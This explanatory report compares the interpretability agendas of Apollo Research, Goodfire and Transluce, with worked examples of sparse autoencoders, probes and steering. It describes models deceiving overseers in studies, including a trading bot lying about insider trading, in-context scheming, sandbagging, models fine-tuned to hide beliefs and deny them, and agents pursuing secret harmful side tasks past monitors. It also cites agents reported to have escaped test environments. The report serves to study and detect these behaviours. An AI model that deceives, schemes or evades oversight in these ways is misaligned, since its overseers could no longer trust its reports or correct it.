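# Research agendas of interpretability startups and nonprofits founded from 2023 to 2025

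## What interpretability is and which organisations are compared

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Most of the networks discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots and AI agents. Developers design the training process, but a network acquires its abilities from data, and in most cases nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, sets a practical standard for understanding. Knowledge of a network's mechanisms counts if it helps someone predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

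Several new organisations began working on interpretability between 2023 and 2025. Apollo Research, in London, started with detecting deception. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, started with tools for editing models, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, started with AI systems that describe other AI systems. Each published a research agenda, a statement of which questions it would work on and why. Comparing the agendas requires a few technical terms, which can be explained with an invented example.

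### From text to activations

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The model receives the shop's records along with each question. A customer asks where their parcel is, and the model replies, "Your parcel left this morning," although the records show that it is still in the warehouse.

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's list based on that token and the ones before it, so by the middle layers, the list for "left" can contain information about the parcel, the question and the warehouse record as well as the word itself. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.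 A layer's activations at one token form a vector, x, which is a point in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions.

A neuron is one unit of the network, with one activation for each token. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 of them. Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time, but they found that many neurons respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a much-cited neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, although Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that it simply responds to pointed shapes.

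The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, the natural unit is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. A network can have more features than neurons if these directions overlap.

A toy layer with two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: "delivery" along (1, 0), "apology" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "false statement" along (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of x and the feature's direction, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. If only "false statement" is active, at strength 1, then x = (−0.5, −0.87), and the readings are −0.5 for "delivery", −0.5 for "apology" and 1 for "false statement". Discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If "delivery"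 is also active at strength 1, x becomes (0.5, −0.87), and the reading for both active features is 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at a time. Real layers have less of this interference because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions of concepts.

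A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It has an encoder, which turns activations into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns feature strengths back into activations:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and usually many more entries than x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

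loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original x. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Designers usually hold the columns of D at length one, since training could otherwise lower the second term just by shrinking f and enlarging D. If the toy layer's three directions are the rows of E and the columns of D, and b and c are zero, the input (−0.5, −0.87) gives f = (0, 0, 1), and the decoder returns the input exactly.

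This procedure does not supply the third feature's label, "false statement". A person or another AI model has to read the texts that activate the feature and propose a label, which can be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring passage. This was one of several disappointments that later led researchers to look for better units.

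A probe computes a score directly from x, without the dictionary. To build one, researchers collect answers they already know to be true or false, record x for each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b is high for the false answers. In the simplest version, w is the average x over false answers minus the average over true ones.

In steering, researchers intervene while the model runs by replacing x with x + αv, where the steering vector v is a direction and α is a chosen strength. In the toy layer, adding the "false statement" direction with α = −1 turns (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0), and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. Researchers can find out only by experiment whether the shop's model would then write "still in the warehouse".

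### Explaining, detecting and changing

These tools are used to explain a mechanism, detect a behaviour or change a behaviour. Arb Research lists these aims as separate lines of work in its yearly review of technical AI safety. A tool that succeeds at one may not succeed at the others.

An explanation of the parcel answer would trace how the warehouse record and the customer's question led, layer by layer, to the word "left". Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The approach is attractive because it can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. For example, a small model trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) turned out to use a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, instead of carrying digits as a person would.

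Detecting a behaviour requires only a signal that reliably accompanies it, and that signal may reveal almost nothing about how the behaviour arises. Developers already find detection useful. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic runs probes that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. However, researchers must name the concept they want to detect in advance and supply examples of it.

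To change a model's behaviour, researchers need to find what causes it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, so a direction that indicates a false answer may not be one that produces it. Interventions do sometimes work. In a comment under the launch letter of Transluce, a user of its first tools described asking the model Llama how many r's there are in "berry". Llama answered zero. The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" also abbreviates rupees, and once the user suppressed them, Llama answered two. This is only one user's report about one question, and UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, states that no method of intervening on a running model's internals has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique.

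Interpretability differs from behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs and actions. A behavioural evaluation of the shop's model would feed it many invented records and questions and count the false answers. This takes comparatively few resources, works on models whose internals are secret, and measures what people care about. But it has trouble distinguishing a model that misread the record from one that represented the record correctly and contradicted it. It also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. Anthropic had reason to doubt that its model Claude Mythos Preview did so. According to Astral Codex Ten, a probe for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, gave a positive result in 8 to 17% of cases. Apollo Research argued early on that examining internals together with behaviour gives stronger assurance than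 examining behaviour alone. This argument is sound, but the added assurance can be no more reliable than the method used to read the internals.

### How to score a detector

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Say a probe scores seven of the shop's answers. The three false answers get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the four true ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.7, the probe flags two of the three false answers and none of the true ones. Its detection rate, the share of bad cases it flags, is 67%, and its false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three false answers but also flags one of the four true ones, so the rates rise to 100% and 25%.

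AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The seven answers form twelve such pairs, and the false answer scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice, because the behaviours it is meant to detect are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are false, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of them but raises 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The detection rate at a very low false positive rate is therefore the more useful figure for monitoring.

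### The organisations and their legal forms

The three main organisations differ in who owns them and who pays them, and four terms cover the possibilities.

A nonprofit may earn money but may not pay it out to owners. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* states that the net earnings of a US charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not benefit private shareholders or individuals. A fiscal sponsor is an existing nonprofit that receives donations for a project that lacks its own tax-exempt status and oversees the spending. Northeastern Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the sponsor's typical fee as 5 to 15% of revenue. A venture-backed company sells shares to investment funds that expect the shares to gain value as the company grows. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against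 the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

A venture-backed company can also be a PBC, and the balancing duty is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the best-known version of the form, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the intended beneficiaries. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

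| Organisation | Founded | First stated target | Legal form at launch | Latest stated legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Announced May 2023 | Detecting deception, through internals and behaviour | Project under a fiscal sponsor | PBC with outside investors, since January 2026 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Tools for developers to understand, edit and debug models | Venture-backed PBC | Unchanged |
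| Transluce | Launched October 2024 | Open, scalable, AI-driven tools for understanding AI systems | Nonprofit | Unchanged |

Apollo Research (2023) defined deception as a model appearing aligned with its overseers' aims while concealing that it is not. The nonprofit Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time. On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced its change to a public benefit corporation (PBC), an option it had already named in 2023. Goodfire was already a PBC when Deng (2024) presented its plans in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, and *AI Needs Interpretability*, an undated page by its investor Salesforce Ventures, also describes it as one. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, confirms that Transluce remains a 501(c)(3) nonprofit.

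The organisations' first targets roughly match the three aims. Apollo set out to detect, Goodfire to change and Transluce to explain, but Apollo also worked on superposition from the start, and Transluce's first tools covered behaviour as well as internals.

A small organisation's choice of which behaviour to study matters because much of the work is specific to that behaviour. A probe for false statements needs a collection of true and false statements, people to check the labels, and test cases unlike the training cases. Little of this helps with detecting flattery, for example. Even within one behaviour, the result may not generalise. A probe is limited by the quality of its examples, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and a model may represent several versions of a concept in different directions. A probe trained on false claims about parcels could miss a reply that misleads by leaving out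 something about a refund.

How much this limits the work depends on whether models have "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that any deception would require. UK AISI lists this as an open question. A detector aimed at such mechanisms could cover cases that its builders never tried. If there are none, each form of deception may need its own detector, and a group that spends its first years on one form will have learned mainly about that one. UK AISI also asks whether lie detectors keep working as models become more capable, and whether training a model against a detector makes the detector less effective.

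## 2023 to early 2025: Apollo Research and the detection of deception

Apollo Research focused on deception because most other safeguards fail when a model hides its faults. Developers can retrain a model whose aims visibly differ from theirs, or decide not to release it, but they have no reason to do either if the model conceals the difference. In its founding announcement of May 2023, Apollo Research called deception a crucial component of many catastrophic scenarios and argued that detecting it comes before many possible solutions. With a good detector, researchers could check whether a new training method had really corrected a model's aims, developers could learn whether a model was deceiving them before they released it, and lawmakers could see concrete failures.

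The founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so they thought evaluators would eventually have to examine the models' internals. But they judged that interpretability was not yet usable on the most advanced models, so they split the work into two arms. The interpretability arm would study superposition and develop a new method. The behavioural arm would break deception into components, such as having goals, reasoning about how to reach them and situational awareness, and test for each. Testing the components separately was partly a precaution, because it did not require building a fully deceptive model. The founders planned to combine the two arms later in a single suite of evaluations.

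The first step of this argument is stronger than the later ones. Concealment matters wherever a model pursues the wrong aims, although it matters little when a person causes a catastrophe by misusing an obedient model. The claim that detection comes first depends on the detector staying accurate once people act on its results. If developers retrain a model until the detector stops flagging it, they may get an honest model or one whose deception the detector misses.

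The weakest step in Apollo's argument was the claim that detection was the most tractable way to address the problem. The announcement barely explains this claim, and a commenter asked why the team believed it. Later experience suggests that detection was harder than the founders thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and without them cannot measure how reliable a detector is. Chughtai had worked on Apollo's main deception detector.

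### Behavioural tests: insider trading and scheming

Apollo's best-known early result was a simulation of insider trading (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023). In it, a language model plays a trading bot called Alpha, and its prompt includes past messages with the firm's employees. The model receives a tip that company policy forbids it to trade on. If it trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie. Apollo presented the simulation at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit as evidence that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. According to Apollo Research (2024), the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to the simulation in a speech.

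*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, December 2024) extended this work to scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that developers or users did not intend. "In-context" means that the model finds its goal in the prompt, so the study shows what models can do when given a goal, and much less about whether training gives them such goals. Apollo had said in a reply under its announcement that it would work in this order, first testing for deceptive capabilities with a great deal of help, then reducing the help, and only then studying which training methods incline models to deceive. Early on, the team tried to skip ahead and show from start to finish how training on outcomes could make a model deceptive, but it found the project far too large and cut it back drastically.

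Both studies showed that models of 2023 and 2024 could deceive in constructed scenarios, which few people would still dispute. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several incidents from the preceding months in which autonomous agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.

Researchers later used the insider-trading scenario to test deception detectors, but its label as deception is disputable. Smith and colleagues point out that the prompt in effect instructs the model to play a character. The model may be deceiving its manager, or it may be writing a story in which Alpha deceives a manager, with no intention of misleading any real person. They found some evidence that models may treat such scenarios as fiction in MASK, a benchmark of role-play scenarios that give models a reason to lie. When they asked Google's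 Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In one scenario it also added stage directions to its reply. If the model is only writing a story, a detector of deceptive intent would be correct not to flag the response, but the researcher would record a miss.

### The interpretability arm's first papers

The other arm meanwhile worked on general problems that had no special connection to deception. One was a weakness of sparse autoencoders. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct a layer's activations x, so it spends features on whatever makes x vary, even if the later layers ignore it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the network's final output instead. They replaced x with the reconstruction x̂, ran the remaining layers with their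 weights frozen, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original probabilities y:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The second is the same sparsity penalty as before. A feature is now worth keeping only if it helps preserve the network's predictions.

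On GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by about the same amount. The ordinary SAE needed an average of 69.4 active features per token, and the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. However, with the end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers no longer resembled the original ones, so the network may have been reaching the same answer by a different route. That would be a serious defect in a tool for explaining how a network works. A third version added a penalty for departing from the original activations in later layers. It used 36.8 features per token and stayed much closer to the original route, which makes it the more useful of the two new versions for explanation. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

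The second project concerned the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 give exactly the same outputs as 1 and 6, since only the product matters, and anyone who tries to interpret the 2 by itself is studying an accident. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this freedom degeneracy and argue that it obscures the structure of real networks. To measure it, they compare the trained network, with weights θ*, to versions with other weights θ:

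L(θ) = average over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here x is an input to the whole network and f_θ(x) is the output. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings for which L is below a small tolerance ε. The effective number of parameters is then

N = 2ε · d/dε log V(ε)

In the example with two weights, the settings that nearly preserve the original behaviour form a thin band around the curve where the product of the weights is 6. The band's width grows with √ε, so log V contains the term ½ log ε, and the effective number of parameters, N, is 1.

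Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that a description of a network that ignores this freedom would be easier to interpret. Their method based on this idea, the Local Interaction Basis, gave mostly negative results. In its 2024 review, Apollo Research admitted that it had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months, for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. Still, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) acknowledges research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration for parameter decomposition, which Apollo's interpretability researchers continued elsewhere after they left.

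### How the deception probe worked

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which brought together Apollo's interpretability and behavioural research. Their detector was the simplest kind of probe and used none of the interpretability arm's new methods. They trained it on very simple data and tested it on the sort of scenario that the behavioural arm had built.

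*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's training data, in which each example pairs a short factual statement with one of two instructions. One instruction reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researchers presented the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's own words under both instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained only on the part before the claim became true or false. Any difference between the two sets of activations therefore had to come from the instruction.

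The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced the probe with activations from layer 22. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns the score w·x + b into a probability that the instruction was the deceptive one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

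The researchers fitted w and b on individual tokens, with a penalty on large weights. They scored a whole response by averaging the scores of its tokens. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of ordinary, harmless chat responses from the Alpaca dataset would trigger it.

The tests were much harder than the training data. They included the insider-trading scenario, role-play in which a character has a motive to lie, and sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues cite a reported AUROC above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe trained on statements about topics such as whales could recognise a lie about a stock trade, which suggested that quite different deceptions might share an internal signal.

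In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless responses, but the probe judged each response by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from averages as well, detection on the role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

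Pooling tokens can put the threshold too low. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmless responses, 98 have a hundred tokens each, all scoring 0.2, and two have a single token scoring 0.9. The two high-scoring tokens make up 0.02% of the pool, so a threshold that at most 1% of tokens may exceed falls at 0.2. Both short responses exceed it, which makes the false positive rate for responses 2%, double the intended rate. This error does not affect the AUROC.

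The original researchers had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. They also saw the probe fire on some completely honest responses.

### A toy probe that learns the wrong thing

A probe can do well in training and still miss deception. Suppose, for example, that the activations of the online shop's model have only three numbers. The first is high when the conversation mentions deception, the second is high when the model intends to deceive, and the third depends on the topic. Real activations come without such labels, so the researchers do not know what each number represents.

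| Training example | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction, topic A | (0, 0, 1) | honest |
| Honest instruction, topic B | (0, 0, 3) | honest |
| Deceptive instruction, topic A | (2, 1, 1) | deceptive |
| Deceptive instruction, topic B | (2, 1, 3) | deceptive |

The average is (0, 0, 2) for the honest examples and (2, 1, 2) for the deceptive ones. In the simplest kind of probe, w is the deceptive average minus the honest one, (2, 1, 0), and b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. Every deceptive example scores 2.5 and every honest one −2.5, so the probe classifies all its training examples correctly. Logistic regression would find the same direction.

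A customer asks whether an email about a refund is a scam, and the model truthfully explains how the scam works. Its activations are (2, 0, 2) and the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe raises a false alarm. Another customer asks about a parcel, and the model lies without mentioning deception. The activations are (0, 1, 2) and the score is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the probe misses the lie.

The probe errs because talk of deception and the intent to deceive always appear together in its training data. It gives more weight to the talk only because the talk varies more. If the researchers add the scam explanation to the honest examples and the parcel lie to the deceptive ones, and weight the examples so that talk of deception appears in half of each group, the averages become (1, 0, 2) for the honest group and (1, 1, 2) for the deceptive group. The difference is (0, 1, 0), and with b = −0.5 the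 probe classifies every case correctly.

Apollo's training pairs had the same weakness, since the two instructions differ only in the words "honest" and "deceptive". A model's activations carry information about the earlier conversation, so the probe could have learned to recognise the intent to deceive, the adoption of a dishonest character, or just which of the two words appeared in the instruction.

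### What the probe picks up

Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes do capture intent. They trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for only 2.5%. This rules out that the probes mainly learn the content of the facts. But it does not show whether they detect intent or wording, because changing the instructions changes both.

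But in their own examples, the probe with Apollo's original instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model that was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had been encouraged to play down the company's problems. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to departures from what the role calls for, in which case it would flag honest answers whenever the prompt asks for a lie.

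von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first each false answer came with a character's prompt and each true answer with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers under the character's prompt. In another test, they asked a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to use square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

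The table lists results for probes built with Apollo's method, which uses honest and deceptive instructions. One of the results is for models trained to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means a probe usually ranks the honest answer as the more deceptive one.

| Test | Model | AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, sandbagging | Llama 3.3 70B | above 0.96 | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
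| Lies about known facts under pressure (MASK) | Gemma 2 9B | 0.374 | Natarajan and colleagues |
| False beliefs, different prompts | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.862 | von Klinski and colleagues |
| False beliefs, same prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.438 | von Klinski and colleagues |
| True answer breaks an instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.170 | von Klinski and colleagues |
| Models trained to lie | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | 0.75 (median) | Cooney and colleagues |

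The fall from 0.862 to 0.438 is strong evidence that the probe had relied on the prompt, and the 0.170 suggests that its scores conflate honesty with obedience. However, von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs as a lie, and a model playing a flat-earther on request is not deceiving anyone in Apollo's sense. Their tests show that the probe detects falsehood poorly, but not that it cannot detect strategic deception.

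Despite these failures, the models' activations usually contain the information needed to distinguish honest from deceptive answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied scored close to zero, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The difficulty is using one set of examples to find a direction that also works on others.

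Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) offer one reason for this in *Caught in the Act*. They repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and searched again. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions. If deception is spread out like this, a single linear probe could learn any of many directions, and its training examples determine which. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build separate probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most. The gain is uncertain. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose the probes after seeing the results. On new synthetic data, the matching probe beat the original for 12 of 16 types of deception.

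### Lies that come from training

None of these tests covers the case that worried Apollo in 2023, in which a model acquires an aim in training and conceals it. To approximate it, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One set, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms". The models stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues could be fairly confident that a denial was a lie and not an error or a reflex.

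They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's probe had a median of 0.85 when prompts told the same base models to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Part of this drop comes from the threshold, since an AUROC of 0.75 means the probe still usually ranked lies above honest answers.

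Training may not be the cause, however. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, without any fine-tuning, to make a model conceal the user's gender, Apollo's probe was again at chance. It seems to have been unable to detect this type of lie at all. Their own probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", did better on the trained models, at 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but this comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors might still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

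### Broader training data

Several results from 2026 suggest that the narrow training data was a larger problem than the use of probes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on the Gemma 3 models failed when the text's style changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on unseen styles. Von Klinski and colleagues used the remedy from the toy example and added cases in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. Their simple linear probe then scored 0.976 with both answers under the same character's prompt. They designed the training data with these tests in mind, so other confusions may remain.

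Hollinsworth and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They aimed to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In most of the examples, as in the parcel case, the model's answer contradicts a record it has been shown, so the transcript alone is enough to label the answer. They also used larger probes that combine information from many layers and tokens. In many of the tests, they appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

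They tested these probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong text monitor. The probes also took far less compute to run.

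However, they set each threshold on the test data itself, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. This choice can greatly affect how many cases a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed Gemini's actions, so it could detect only evidence of falsification in the text, not Gemini's intentions.

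The most informative comparison involves hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Two of these models can give the same denial, true for one and false for the other, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately failed at mathematics. These results are much better than those from Apollo's recipe, and they are strong evidence that broad training data helps. They are weaker evidence for probes in particular, because a simple baseline, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny the lie when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the recommended probe.

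Two limits affect Apollo's original aim. A detector of knowing falsehoods misses statements that are true but misleading, such as a reply about a refund that leaves out an important condition. A model's beliefs can also depend on the character it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users of the free version. The probe detected the lies to business customers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When free users asked about the same goal, it caught only 2% of the denials, perhaps because the model in that role did not believe it had the goal. A developer who questioned this model before release without posing as a business customer would probably have found nothing wrong.

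## 2024 to 2025: Goodfire and the editing of models for customers

Goodfire wanted to sell developers tools for changing a model, whereas a deception probe only flags possible deception. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which chief executive Eric Ho published in November 2024, likens AI models to software that nobody can debug. A developer who dislikes a model's behaviour can rewrite the prompt, but this soon brings diminishing returns and may break something that worked before. The alternative is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, which takes data, money and expertise, and the model may pick up an accidental pattern in the examples. Ho argued that a prompt is an indirect attempt to activate certain features, so developers should be able to set the features themselves.

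Goodfire first set out to build tools that would let developers see which features a model was using, trace a bad answer to some of those features, and turn them up or down. Ho accepted that steering would supplement prompts, not replace them, and that developers should still fine-tune a model to add new knowledge.

The plan would work only if an SAE could find the features that developers care about, and if changing one feature left the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. Ho's post offered little evidence that either was true. It mainly presented a chart of response length at different strengths of a conciseness edit and a screenshot of "Conscious Llama", a steered model that would discuss its own consciousness at length.

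### How Ember worked

Goodfire released a demonstration on Llama 3 8B in September 2024 and its commercial platform, Ember, that December. Ember let developers query and edit two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, over the internet. Goodfire had to use open-weight models because running an SAE requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of closed models do not share.

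To prepare a model, Goodfire ran a large collection of real chatbot conversations through it, recorded the activations at one layer and trained an SAE on them. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* lists this as layer 19 in the smaller model and layer 50 in the larger one, where an average of 121 features were active at a time. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which describes the September demonstration, reports that SAEs trained on web pages found interesting features, but that these worked less well for editing a chatbot. The researchers suspected that many features governing the style of a reply occur on the special tokens that structure a chat, which web pages lack.

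Goodfire then used Anthropic's model Claude to label the features. Claude read passages that activated a feature to different degrees and proposed what they had in common. To score a label, Goodfire asked a language model to use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. This checks whether the label describes when the feature is active, but a customer needs to know what changing the feature will do. Goodfire found that the labels were often poor for the most influential features. Many of these features are active on punctuation and special tokens, where the model being studied had stored information about the context. Claude tended to miss that information and describe only the token.

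A developer could search the labels or start from a reply. For a reply, the demonstration ranked features by their effect on one token, such as "left" in "Your parcel left this morning". It calculated how much a small increase in each feature's strength would raise that token's score relative to the average token, and added up the effects over all positions in the text.

Ember also had a tool called Auto Steer, which needed only a short request such as "be funny". According to *Mind the Coherence Gap* (Sprejer, 2025), Auto Steer generated examples with and without the requested behaviour, looked for features that distinguished them, optimised the strengths of those features and returned a short list of edits.

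The edit itself took place while the model was running. An SAE never reconstructs a layer's activations x perfectly, so Goodfire calculated the part that the reconstruction x̂ had missed and added it back after the edit:

e = x − x̂

x̃ = D f̃ + c + e

Here f̃ is the list of feature strengths after the developer's change, D and c are the decoder's weights and offsets, and x̃ replaces x in the rest of the computation. If the developer raises a single feature by α, everything else cancels and the formula becomes

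x̃ = x + α d

where d is that feature's column of D. This is ordinary steering, with a direction that comes from the SAE.

In the toy layer with two neurons, where "delivery" points along (1, 0) and "apology" along (−0.5, 0.87), strengthening one feature can weaken the other. Suppose x = (1, 0.1) while the shop's model is answering a question about a parcel. The SAE finds "delivery" at strength 1 and nothing else, so x̂ = (1, 0) and e = (0, 0.1). The shop wants a more apologetic tone and raises "apology" from 0 to 1. The new activations are (0.5, 0.97), and the reading for "delivery" falls from 1 to 0.5 because the two directions overlap. If the shop raises "apology" to 2 instead, the activations become (0, 1.84) and the reading for "delivery" is 0. The later layers would then receive a strong signal to apologise without any sign that the question was about a delivery.

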